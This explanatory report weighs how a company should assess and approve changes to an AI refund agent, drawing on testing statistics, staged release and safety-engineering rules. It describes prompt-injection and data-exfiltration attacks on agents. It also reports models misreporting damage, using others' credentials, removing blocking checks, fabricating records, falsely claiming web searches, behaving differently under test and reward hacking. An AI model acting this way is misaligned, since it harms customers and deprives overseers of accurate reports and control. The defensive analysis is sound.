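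Software can do part of this work. *AgentFlow* (2026) builds a graph from an agent's code and tests whether outside text can enter the agent's context, whether the agent can run a sensitive tool, and whether that context can reach the tool's inputs. *ATAG* (2025) lists every path from an exposed agent to an attacker's goal and sorts the paths by risk. *FAVA* (2026) gives a solver a graph of permissions and a set of rules, such as one that forbids the agent from sending anything over the network if a secret could reach the sending step. For a finite graph, *FAVA* proves that any permissions the solver allows will satisfy the rules. The proof covers only the arrows in the graph, and a hidden or mislabelled permission would leave an arrow out.

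The time in step 7 runs until both the agent's work and its access have ended. OpenAI points out that stopping a task may leave a token valid at another service, while revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. The company also shouldn't rely on the agent to report a problem. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), an experiment with small open models, the agent's report omitted or misstated the damage in 172 of 739 cases, or about 23%.

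### The refund agent over six hours

Suppose a fault begins at 9 a.m. and nobody stops the agent until 3 p.m. At 2,000 cases a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, the agent handles 500 in that time. If it wrongly pays the full $200 on every one, the company loses $100,000.

The worst case is higher than that, because 500 is the number of customers who write in, and nothing in the release ties the number of refunds to the number of customers. If the harness gets stuck in a loop and issues one refund a second, it issues 21,600 in six hours, at a cost of $4.32 million.

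Shi and colleagues describe reports from December 2025 about the Doubao AI Phone, whose built-in agent could tap the screen for its user. Users asked it to grab tickets in flash sales, and it tapped far faster than a person could. WeChat and Alipay mistook the users for bots and froze their accounts. In the researchers' reconstruction, the agent taps every 50 milliseconds, and the phone's permission check allows this because it covers only whether the agent may tap, not how often.

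A cap in the payment system limits the loss from either fault to $5,000 a day. The looping agent reaches the cap after 25 refunds, in less than half a minute, and the agent that pays $200 on every case reaches it in 18 minutes. If the fault runs past midnight, the counter resets and the company loses another $5,000, which a rolling 24-hour limit would prevent.

The payment system has to enforce the daily refund cap. If the harness keeps the count, a bug that sends the agent into a loop might also reset the counter. Once the agent reaches the cap, customers with genuine claims have to wait for staff. A $5,000 cap would delay few customers if the company normally refunds $3,000 a day. If it normally refunds $20,000, the cap would stop ordinary work every morning, and the company would have to choose a higher figure and accept a larger potential loss.

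| New effect | Six hours with no enforced limit | Possible limit | Six hours with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | $4.32 million at one a second | The payment system stops at $5,000 in any 24 hours | $5,000 |
| Wrong or abusive replies | 21,600 at one a second | The mail system allows one reply per open case | 500 |
| Disclosure of customer records | Every record the agent can read | The database releases only the record for the open case, and replies go only to the address on file | A leak needs a wrong address on file or some other route out |

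The last row shows why disclosure needs separate treatment. The formula multiplies a rate by a loss per action, but one email can contain one customer's record or ten thousand, so the rate is little help in estimating the loss. The company may also recover some mistaken refunds, but it can't undo the disclosure of a customer's medical history to a stranger. For an effect like this, it is more useful to ask whether it can happen at all and how many people a single action could affect.

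### Combinations that are worse than their parts

Once the refund agent can send replies, it has the full "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) advises people who combine tools themselves never to have all three together, because data theft through untrusted content fails if any one is missing.

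A single tool can supply all three. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, the site where programmers share code. It let an agent read comments that anyone could write, read private projects, and publish changes that could contain what it had found in those projects.

The outside channel can also be very narrow. In July 2026 Willison described an attack by Ayush Paul on the tool that Anthropic's Claude uses to fetch web pages. The tool blocked web addresses that the model had made up but followed links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told the agent to find its user's profile by following the links in order. The letters the agent chose spelled out the user's name, and Paul also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic has since fixed the vulnerability.

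The trifecta covers only the theft of data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to other harm with three properties:

- A: the agent processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes something or communicates externally.

An agent should have at most two of these within one session. If it needs all three, it must have human supervision or some other reliable check.

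Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant. The assistant could read messages only from trusted senders, which removes untrusted input (A). It could instead work in a test environment with no private data, which removes access to sensitive information (B). Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, which restricts external communication (C).

The refund agent follows the rule today because staff check its drafts, but it would break the rule after the release. A can't be removed, because the agent's job is to read mail from strangers. Without B, the agent could explain the returns policy but couldn't look up an order. The only remaining option is to remove C, which the company wants to expand.

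Willison welcomed the rule but later added a correction in his series *Prompt injection* (2025). Meta's diagram marks the combination of A and C as safe, and he argues that it isn't. If the company took away the customer records but left the agent with emails and a refund tool, text hidden in an email could still cost the company $200 each time. Meta might answer that a payment system is sensitive and so falls under B, but then the result depends on how somebody labels the tool, and a team in a hurry will choose the convenient label.

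Meta also lets an agent change its pair of properties partway through a session. It might browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The company could similarly split the work between two sessions. The first would read the email and fill in a form with an order number and a reason from a fixed list. The second would start fresh, receive only the form, check the delivery record and pay. The form would block hidden instructions but not a false reason. McKerchar considers more thorough designs of this kind promising, but he found in May 2026 that no mainstream agent software had adopted them.

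The rule doesn't help with the agent that loops, because no attacker is involved. Meta states that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. Other combinations also need checking, such as one OpenAI names, a command shell with unrestricted network access, which can bypass controls placed on individual tools. In Goel's small experiment with GPT-5.1, the agent behaved unsafely in all ten unprotected runs of a test in which a build script could send secrets out.

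### Limits inside limits

Any one control may fail, so engineers put several around the same agent. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes nested controls that start with a sandbox around the running program and add limits on files, network access, the rate of calls to other services, and total spending.

The payment system could limit the refund agent to ten refunds a minute, one refund per case and $5,000 a day. Over six hours, the rate limit alone would allow 3,600 refunds, or $720,000. The per-case limit alone would allow $100,000, and the daily cap $5,000. The strictest limit that still works determines the company's loss, so if the daily cap failed, the company would lose $100,000 instead of millions.

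All three limits depend on the payment system, though, so one bad update could remove them together. The company could also pay refunds from a separate account that never holds more than $20,000. Willison similarly advises tying any credentials a coding agent can see to non-production accounts with strict spending limits.

Each layer also covers less than its name suggests. McKerchar notes that a sandbox gives no protection against misuse of the tools the agent needs for its job, so it is nearly irrelevant to refunds. Hiding a key from the agent helps, but an agent that still writes the web request can send it, along with the key, to an attacker's server. He prefers what he calls sealed tools, where a separate program holds the key and makes the call in a fixed form. A sealed refund tool would accept a case number and an amount, and refund only the card used for the purchase. The agent could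 still refund the wrong customer, but it couldn't pay an accomplice who had never bought anything.

Lists of approved destinations have failed when outsiders could collect data at an address on the list. Salesforce's list for its agent included a domain whose registration had expired, so researchers bought the domain and received customer data there. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact Anthropic's own servers, so other researchers hid their own account key in a document and had the agent upload files to their account. Both controls blocked everything they were supposed to block, but the people who wrote the lists had considered only whether an address was familiar and not who could collect data there.

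### Scoring the blast radius

A company with dozens of agents may want a single blast radius number for each. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (2026) weights each service by importance and defines a credential's blast radius as the total weight of the services reachable from it. A second version multiplies that total by the probability that someone compromises the credential. Suppose the customer database has a weight of 5, the mail system 2 and the payment system 8. A key to all three scores 15, or 0.3 if the chance of compromise is 2%. Credentials in exposed places, especially an inbox that anyone can write to, should therefore give access to very little.

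*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) applies the same idea to single actions by an agent that repairs servers. A simulator runs the proposed repair. The score multiplies each nearby service's traffic by the estimated probability that the repair degrades it, then adds up the results. A service counts as degraded if its slowest responses take over 50% longer or its error rate rises by more than five percentage points. The score is closer to a forecast of the damage than an upper bound on it, and it requires a good simulator, which doesn't exist for customers' moods.

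Other schemes rely on human ratings. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) rates a system's criticality, autonomy, access permissions and impact radius. According to *Attack Surface and Capability Metrics*, each rating runs from 1 to 4, and the four are multiplied to give a score. Scores up to 6 are low, 7 to 24 are medium, and anything higher is high. The Cloud Security Alliance gives a score of 1 to a simple content helper and 48 to an agent that can change access policies on live systems.

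The refund agent might score 3 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 12 today and 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 after the release, which correctly reflects a big change. But if the company adds the $5,000 cap and lowers the impact rating to 2, the score falls only to 54, which is still high, even though the worst loss from refunds falls by a factor of 864. The refund agent also still scores higher than the agent that can rewrite access policies, and few security teams would agree with that ranking.

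Adding ratings instead of multiplying them causes a different problem, which is that a severe harm can score too low if it affects few people. *Bounded Agents* (2026) scores a resource as 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity, each between 0 and 1. A user's calendar entry gets 0.14 and a shared team document 0.40. A leak of one customer's medical details might rate 0.1 for scope, 1 for irreversibility and 1 for sensitivity, which gives only 0.64. Shi and colleagues take the largest of three similar ratings, so the same leak scores 1. That is safer for rare disasters, but every routine email to a customer would also score 1, because a sent email can't be taken back.

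*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) uses three tiers of tools, with penalties of 0, 1 and 4, to steer an agent towards the least risky way of doing a task. The top tier covers anything irreversible, visible to outsiders or able to transfer value, so both of the refund agent's new tools belong there. The steep rise in penalties should stop the agent from choosing one irreversible action over a few reversible ones. This works only for very short chains, because each tool used also adds one point, so four reversible steps in the middle tier always score worse than one irreversible step.

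Two further schemes don't fit this purpose despite their names. The "compositional blast radius" in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) measures how far apart two actions lie in a company's hierarchy of resources, weighted by sensitivity. The distance between reading a payment record and deleting it is zero, and the paper warns that distance isn't a measure of severity. OWASP's AIVSS raises the severity score of a known software flaw to reflect ten features of agents. According to the security company Spektion, it depends on a published flaw with an existing score. It therefore wouldn't cover a customer who lies about a parcel, because the lie doesn't exploit a published flaw.

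Scores like these can help a company decide which of fifty changes to examine first. For a decision about a single change, "at most $5,000 a day" is more useful than a score of 54 because a finance director can dispute a dollar amount.

### Does reach exaggerate the risk?

The main objection is that a company cares about what an agent will do, and reach only measures what it could do. Employees can reach many things they never misuse. If the company treats every possible harm as likely, it will restrict the agent until it is useless, and McKerchar admits that pilot projects have failed this way.

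Some evidence supports the objection. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, the experimenters left an administrator's credential where the agent could find it, and the agent used it in none of 288 runs. That credential would have dominated a graph of the agent's reach. But the finding is weaker than it looks, because the agent never saw the credential. In only three runs it queried the place where the credential was stored, and in 127 it tried some other identity.

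Anthropic got more impressive results from its tests of auto mode, in which a classifier screens a coding agent's actions. It commissioned an outside firm to try 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's models. If an agent resists every attack, heavy restrictions on what it can reach seem hard to justify.

However, finding no successful attacks in testing doesn't guarantee that later attacks will fail. Even if the 720 attempts had been independent, a true success rate of 0.4% could have produced no successes. At that rate, an attacker who sends 250 emails in an afternoon can expect about one success. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that later the same month a researcher published an attack that worked in most of a handful of runs. Willison would like to believe the problem is solved,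 but he responded to Anthropic's results by looking harder for ways to run agents without access to anything harmful.

The complaint about lost usefulness applies more to approvals than to limits. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. In one study, 1,053 paid testers caught a planted dangerous command only 13.6% of the time, compared with 89% for the classifier. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Staff who approve 2,000 replies a day would probably do no better, so the check that the release removes may catch fewer problems than the company thinks.

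A cap set somewhat above normal spending doesn't interrupt anyone on an ordinary day, and it can allow the agent more freedom. Huang and Zhou observe that OpenAI's coding agent Codex can run in a fully automatic mode because its sandbox limits the damage. Similarly, the $5,000 cap makes it reasonable to let the refund agent pay without asking.

The objection is stronger for data than for money, because money can be capped at an amount and data has no such natural unit. An agent that can open only the current customer's record will miss a fraudster who uses six accounts, and an agent that can't search the web won't find out that the courier is on strike. OpenAI warns that if controls make legitimate work difficult, people turn to tools with fewer controls. When the company decides whether to limit this kind of access, it has to weigh the loss of usefulness against a harm it can't reverse,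 so it needs a rough estimate of how often the agent would cause that harm.

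## Measuring behaviour before and after the change

Limits on an agent's reach reduce the damage a wrong action can do, but they don't show how often the agent will take one. The company has to run the agent to find that out. People who favour measurement think most questions about a change have to be answered this way, because nobody can work out from a change's wording how a model will react to it.

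In ordinary software, an engineer can often trace which code a change affects and rerun only the tests that use that code. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), which studies one organisation's agent, points out that engineers can't select test questions this way after changing an agent. The model reads the whole system prompt before each decision, so a new line about refunds could alter its reply to a customer who has forgotten a password.

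*The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026) provides the best evidence for this view. It compares agents with and without "skills", which are written procedures for common tasks. A short description of each skill stays in the agent's prompt, and the agent chooses whether to open the full text. AI tools had written the skills to fix the agents' own earlier failures. Over 18 comparisons on office tasks, the skills turned 553 failures into passes and 324 passes into failures, and every comparison included some passes that became failures.

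Tank and Nama read the transcripts behind the 81 new failures on questions about financial documents. In 14 of them the agent had never opened a skill, and its behaviour seems to have changed just because the skill descriptions were in the prompt. They ran each task only once per version, so some of the failures may be due to chance. Still, nobody could have predicted from the descriptions which tasks would break. The refund tool's description will likewise be in the prompt for every case, including those that have nothing to do with money.

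The effect of the harness is just as hard to predict. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* reports results from ShellBench, a test of personal errands such as handling email and bills. Meta's Muse Wonder Full succeeded 56% of the time in one harness and 38.1% in another. A vendor's published score is therefore a poor guide to how the new model will perform in the company's own software.

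Enforced controls such as the $200 limit don't need this kind of measurement. But the model makes thousands of decisions within that limit, and a company that only reads the release before approving it is guessing what those decisions will be.

### Running the same cases through both versions

A regression is something that worked before a change and fails after it. In a paired regression test, the old and new versions handle the same cases, so any difference comes from the change or from chance. For the refund agent it might go like this:

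1. Collect past cases that staff resolved correctly, add some invented attacks, and connect the agent to a fake payment system and mailbox.
2. Run both versions on every case, preferably several times.
3. Sort the cases into four groups: passed both times, failed both times, newly passed and newly failed.
4. Check whether the new failures and new passes differ by more than chance would explain.
5. Read the new failures.

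The old agent couldn't issue refunds, so it can't serve as a baseline for them. The company has to compare the new agent's refund decisions with those staff made in the same cases.

For step 4, Tank and Nama use McNemar's test, which counts only the cases whose result differed between the two runs. If the change to the agent made no difference, each of these cases is equally likely to have improved or got worse. In one of their comparisons, ten cases improved and two got worse, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. In another, 45 improved and 41 got worse, which chance could easily produce. With 18 comparisons, about one should look significant at the 5% level by chance. After Tank and Nama corrected for this, three comparisons remained significant, all from the same model and harness on spreadsheet tasks.

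An agent's average score can rise even when a change breaks important cases, for example if the new version fixes 50 password cases but breaks 40 refund cases. *CASPER* (2026) takes up an earlier argument that testers should compare groups of closely related cases, because one failed case is too little to count as a regression in an AI system and the overall score is too coarse. For the refund agent, these groups could include lost parcels, damaged goods and double charges.

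Repeating each case also reduces noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (Wang, 2025) found that in paired comparisons, the noise from a model answering the same question differently usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which answering each question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and answering four times cuts it by half. Miller advises against turning down the model's randomness setting to get steadier results, because this can change the model's behaviour, and the company would then be testing an agent it doesn't plan to release.

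### How many tests are enough

Suppose the old version handles 80% of cases correctly and the new one 77%. That is 60 more mistakes a day, yet a small test could easily miss it. *AgentAssay* (2026) gives a standard formula for the number of tests each version needs:

n = (a + b)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Here p and q are the two pass rates, a depends on the rate of false alarms the company will tolerate, and b depends on the share of real falls it is willing to miss. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching the fall, a is 1.96, b is 0.84, and the company needs about 2,900 tests per version. *AgentAssay* tests only for falls, not improvements, which lowers a to 1.64 and the number of tests to about 2,300 per version.

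The formula is for two unrelated sets of tests. Miller explains that running both versions on the same cases removes much of the noise, because the same cases tend to be hard for both. If the two versions produce different results on only 10% of cases, running both on about 870 cases would be enough.

Few teams have 870 well-graded cases. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns that with fewer than a few hundred, the usual error bars greatly understate the uncertainty. In the extreme case, an agent passes 50 out of 50 cases and the usual formula gives an error of exactly zero.

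When every test is clean, the company can use a different calculation to bound the failure rate. If the agent fails with probability p, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, so the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than that. After 1,000 clean tests the bound is 0.3%, or six failures a day at 2,000 cases a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day takes 6,000 clean tests, and lowering it to one in a 30-day month takes 180,000.

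Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that recorded no harm to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for it. A program that grades the refund agent only on the amount paid will never find a privacy failure, however many cases it grades.

The tests must also be independent, and often they aren't. If the company writes 100 emails and makes ten variants of each, the variants of an email may all pass or fail together. In the worst case, the company has effectively run only 100 tests, and the bound rises from six failures a day to 60. Miller found that the standard error of one well-known reading test, with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, was three times as large as the usual formula gives, so the test is about as precise as one with a thousand unrelated questions.

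### Passing once and passing every time

A customer who writes twice about the same parcel should get the same answer. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, measured this kind of consistency with 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

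These figures probably overstate how often models get easy questions wrong in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which would matter for the refund agent mainly if customers send photographs of broken goods. The models also answered single questions and used no tools.

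Agents seem to be inconsistent across repeated runs. According to UA.News, the best model on ShellBench, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks. About 10% of the attempts that produced a correct result still broke a safety requirement. In one task, the agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments 40.3% of the time. A single correct refund in testing is therefore weak evidence that the agent will handle the next one correctly. A strict test would count a case as passed only if every repeat passed.

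### Finding the part responsible

When the new version does worse, the team needs to find which part of the release caused it. One way is ablation, which means removing one line or component at a time and rerunning the tests. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes using ablation on the coding agent's system prompt. Weeks of testing had shown no problem, but with ablation Anthropic found that a single limit on reply length had cut one score by 3%.

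For the refund release, the team could test the new model without the refund tool, and the refund tool with the old model. If each works well alone but they work badly together, the team has found an interaction, which removing one part at a time can easily miss. Three parts, each present or absent, give eight combinations, so the team can try them all, but twenty lines of prompt give over a million, which is too many to test. Even removing the twenty lines one at a time should produce about one false alarm at the 5% level, so any line that appears to cause a problem is worth retesting on fresh cases.

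### Attackers are not a random sample

The 3/n bound assumes that future cases will resemble the tests and arrive independently. That is roughly true of emails from ordinary customers, but not of emails from an attacker. Suppose one strange wording gets an undeserved refund, and ordinary customers use it by accident once in 100,000 emails. It would turn up about every 50 days, and 1,000 tests would almost certainly not include it. An attacker who found it would send it again the same morning from other accounts.

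Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that an attack prompt the model nearly always refuses may still succeed occasionally if someone repeats it.

In adversarial testing, people or other AI models deliberately search for failures. The company could give testers a copy of the refund agent with a fake payment system and ask them to obtain money they aren't owed, adapting their approach after each reply. OpenAI gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power for this kind of search. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that these agents found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records without telling the user.

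These searches show what can happen but not how often it will. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* explains that the results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources. A report that testers got a refund after 40 attempts is useful, but a report that they found nothing means little unless the company knows how hard they tried. The company can add every successful attack to its regression tests, though an attacker can usually reword it.

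### Staged release and soak periods

A staged release gives the new version a small share of real traffic and increases that share only if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a larger-scale version of this, in which the company's models move from sandboxed research to employee use and then to public use, with a safety review before each step.

For the refund agent, 1% of traffic is 20 cases a day. If the new version gets one case in ten wrong, a day's 20 cases have an 88% chance of including at least one mistake. A fault that affects one case in 1,000 has only about a 2% chance of appearing that day. The table shows how long the company would have to wait for it to appear, assuming somebody recognises it when it does.

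| Share of traffic | Cases a day | Chance that a one-in-1,000 fault appears within a day | Days for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 2% | 150 |
| 10% | 200 | 18% | 15 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 63% | 3 |
| 100% | 2,000 | 86% | 1.5 |

The first stage is therefore good for catching gross errors while they affect few cases, but a day without problems at 1% doesn't show that rare errors are absent. A small share of cases can also cause a lot of damage. An agent stuck in a loop can issue thousands of refunds from a single case, so the payment system's cap has to be in place before the first stage.

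A soak period is the minimum time a version must spend at one stage, however good its results look. Some faults take time to appear, as well as enough cases. The agent's memory fills up gradually, and a customer may not notice a wrong refund until the card statement arrives. The soak period should be long enough to include the slowest important signal, so if the company checks refunds against returned goods once a fortnight, three days is too short. Anthropic said it would add soak periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might make its coding agent less intelligent.

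### Rolling back

With automatic rollback, monitoring software returns traffic to the previous version when a measure crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person. A more sensitive threshold catches more problems but causes more false alarms. Suppose the new version handles 200 cases a day and customers normally complain about 2% of them, or four. A threshold of ten complaints a day would cause a false alarm about once every four months. If the new version tripled the complaint rate, the rollback would start on the first day about three times in four.

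But customers don't complain about refunds they didn't deserve, so the company also needs a measure of wrong payments, such as the share that contradicts the courier's records. For a severe event, like a reply containing another customer's address, one occurrence should be enough.

Rollback speed also matters. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that a GPT-4o update looked good in small trials but flattered users after release, and that the full rollback took about 24 hours. The refund agent would handle another 2,000 cases in that time. The company should be able to cancel the refund key at once and restore everything else afterwards.

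Restoring the old version also depends on still having the old model, which the vendor may have withdrawn, and the old prompt, harness, tools and credentials. It needs the staff who used to send 2,000 replies a day, too. If they have moved to other jobs, the company can switch back the software, but the drafts will pile up unsent.

To know what to restore and whom to contact, the company needs a record of:

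- which version of each part handled each case, including the model that actually answered if the harness can switch models;
- the text the model received, with any retrieved documents and notes from memory;
- every tool call, its result and time, and the payment system's own transaction number;
- everything the agent wrote to its memory or to other systems;
- every change to the agent, with its date and the share of traffic that received it.

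The last item is easy to neglect. Anthropic had trouble tracing the decline of its coding agent partly because three changes had reached different users at different times. The agent should not be able to edit these records, and the company has to protect them like any other private data because they contain customers' letters.

A rollback affects only what the agent does next. It can't undo a disclosure, recall an email or recover money a customer has withdrawn and spent. An attacker who has learned which arguments work can also try them on the next version. If the agent saved a false note in its memory, the old version will read it too, unless the company also rolls back the memory. Some of this damage can be partly repaired, for example by sending a correction or requesting repayment, but someone has to go through the records and do it.

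AI developers also roll back training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how in February 2026 the company discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview. This was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. The model had started to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic saw both behaviours as signs of reward hacking, or earning a reward without doing the task properly.

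Anthropic returned to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before it had learned these habits, and changed the training environments so that it wouldn't learn them again. Without those changes, the same training might well have produced the same habits. This was close to the best case for a rollback, because a clean copy existed and Anthropic lost only three days of training. The rollback still depended on somebody noticing an odd habit in the model's output, and the fix was incomplete, since two months later Anthropic froze changes to its training environments to overhaul them.

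### Failures that tests miss

Critics object that testing is least reliable for the most serious failures. A disaster that happens once in a million cases probably won't appear in a thousand tests, and developers can't write tests for specific failures they haven't thought of.

Jones and colleagues partly address the problem of rare failures. They estimate the probability that each prompt will make the model misbehave, rather than only recording whether it did, and this probability can be measured even when it is tiny. The highest probabilities grow in a regular way as the set of prompts gets larger, and a plot of −log(−log p) against the logarithm of the number of prompts is close to a straight line. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities from 900 prompts and extended it to forecast the worst result among 90,000. Of their forecasts about misuse, 86% were within a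 factor of ten of the true value.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of one leak a month could mean one every ten months or ten every month. The method also assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and the researchers tested it on attackers who don't adapt. It can help the company estimate accidents among ordinary customers, but the company still has to rely on limits to protect against the worst email that a determined attacker might write.

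Testing with real cases instead of invented ones helps catch failures that nobody imagined. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes OpenAI's method for doing this. Researchers take real, anonymised conversations with an earlier model, delete the last reply and have the new model write a replacement. They tried this on four GPT-5 models with about 1.3 million conversations. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed significantly between models, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Standard tests did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

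The replays also showed that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator and told users that it had searched the web. Nobody had been looking for this behaviour. Replays can reveal such problems without anyone predicting them, though people or software still have to read the replies.

The company could replay last month's 60,000 cases through the refund agent with a fake payment system. If none went wrong, the upper bound on the failure rate would be one in 20,000 cases, or one failure every ten days. But last month's customers knew, or could have found out, that a member of staff read each reply. Once people learn that the agent can pay up to $200 without staff approval, different people will write in, and the replay doesn't include their emails.

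### Models that notice the test

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Infobae reports on a study that OpenAI researchers published in November 2026, which compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in real coding work. The models did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Their reasoning mentioned a test in 57% to 84% of test runs, compared with 5% to 24% in real use.

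The model's success seems to have depended most on what it inferred the test was about. It succeeded 61% of the time when it inferred this correctly, but only 23% when it classified the test as one of resisting planted instructions, presumably because it treated the warning as a trick. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and another test could easily err in the other direction and make a model look safer than it is.

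A before-and-after comparison may rank two versions correctly even if its absolute rates are inaccurate. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives some support for this, reporting that models with better scores on the test also tended to do better in real use. But the distortion caused by models noticing the test cancels out only if both versions notice it equally often. OpenAI finds that each generation gets better at spotting tests, so when the company changes the model, some of the difference it measures may come from the new model spotting the test more often.

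The team can check for this by counting how often each version's reasoning mentions a test, although a model might detect a test without mentioning it. The team can also make the test more realistic. OpenAI warns that inconsistent answers from simulated tools can reveal that even a replay of real conversations is a test, and a simulated payment system that confirms every refund instantly might do the same. Comparing the test results with the first weeks of live traffic takes longer but is more reliable.

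These measurements don't determine how many failures the company should accept, which depends on the harm each failure does. Six wrong refunds a day might cost less than the staff time the agent saves, but leaking six medical records a day would be intolerable. If the team chooses the threshold after seeing the results, with a release deadline close, it will probably choose one that the new version passes.

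## Approving changes against a fixed standard

A team that wants to release a change will tend to decide it is minor, because the team gains from speed, customers or other departments may bear most of the harm, and a small edit looks safe to the person who made it. Supporters of fixed standards conclude that the people who want a change should not decide alone whether it is minor. They want written rules, set before there is a deadline, on which changes need approval, who gives it and on what evidence. Engineers in dangerous industries came to this view largely through accidents that began with a change nobody had thought important.

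### The pipe at Flixborough

On 1 June 1974 an explosion destroyed a chemical plant at Flixborough, in eastern England, and killed 28 people. The plant passed hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, through six reactors in a row. About two months earlier, staff had found a crack in the fifth reactor. They took it out and joined the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe so that production could continue. The two openings were at different heights, so the pipe had two bends, with flexible bellows at each end. Pressure inside a pipe of this shape tends to twist it, and bellows don't resist twisting well.

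The official inquiry found that nobody had calculated these forces. The only drawing was a chalk sketch on the workshop floor. The works engineer had left earlier in the year, the company had not replaced him, and nobody still on site had the training to notice the danger. Nobody disputes that the company skipped the calculation, though some specialists dispute whether this pipe failed first.

The staff saw the modification as a plumbing job that would get the plant running again. The inquiry recommended that companies design and test modifications to the same standard as the original plant. In 1992 OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, introduced a similar legal requirement, called "management of change", for plants that handle dangerous chemicals. Before such a plant changes its chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, it must address the technical basis for the change, its effect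 on safety, any new operating procedures, how long the change will last and who has to authorise it. The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which is a new part that meets the old part's specification.

Nobody can confirm that a new version of a model is a replacement in kind, because no specification covers which refunds the model will approve. This is true even if the new version accepts the same requests and returns the same sort of text.

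A second signature would probably not have prevented the Flixborough explosion by itself. The plant had no one who could calculate the forces, and another manager without that training would have signed too. An approval rule helps only if it brings in a person or a test that can detect the fault.

### Eight questions for a nuclear plant

US nuclear plants have a more exact rule, section 50.59 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, usually written 10 CFR 50.59. It lets a plant make some changes without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first. The baseline is the plant's final safety analysis report, in which the operator describes the plant, the accidents it might suffer and the reasons to think it is safe. As eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* sets out, the operator needs a licence amendment before making a change that would do any of the following:

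1. cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the report covers;
2. cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions;
3. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident;
4. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction;
5. make a different type of accident possible;
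6. make a malfunction with a different result possible;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds back radioactive material;
8. depart from the method of evaluation that the operator used to show that the plant is safe.

The operator also needs an amendment if the change affects the technical specifications in its licence. Removing something counts as a change, just as adding it does.

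The plant's own staff answer these questions, so the people who want the change still have a good deal of power. But they can't choose their own definition of "minor", and they have to keep a written evaluation that gives the basis for each decision. They also send the NRC a summary of these evaluations at least every 24 months. To pass off a risky change as minor, they would have to put bad reasons in writing, where an inspector could find them.

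The company with the refund agent has no safety analysis report, so it would first have to write a short equivalent. A few pages could cover what the agent does, which failures the company has considered, which safeguards it relies on and why it believes they work. The table applies adapted versions of the questions to the refund release and to a later release that replaces only the model.

| Adapted question | The refund release | A model swap three months later |
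|---|---|---|
| Do known failures become more frequent? | Yes. Wrong replies go out that staff would have caught | Unknown until the company runs both versions |
| Does a safeguard become more likely to fail? | Yes. The release removes the staff check | Unknown. The new model may obey hidden text that the old one ignored |
| Does a known failure do more harm? | Yes. The same wrong answer can reach hundreds of customers before anyone sees it | Probably not, if the limits stay the same |
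| Does a safeguard's failure do more harm? | Yes. If the filter for hidden text misses an attack, nobody reads the reply | Probably not |
| Is a new type of failure possible? | Yes. The agent can pay money the company does not owe | Possibly. The new model may use a tool in a way the old one never tried |
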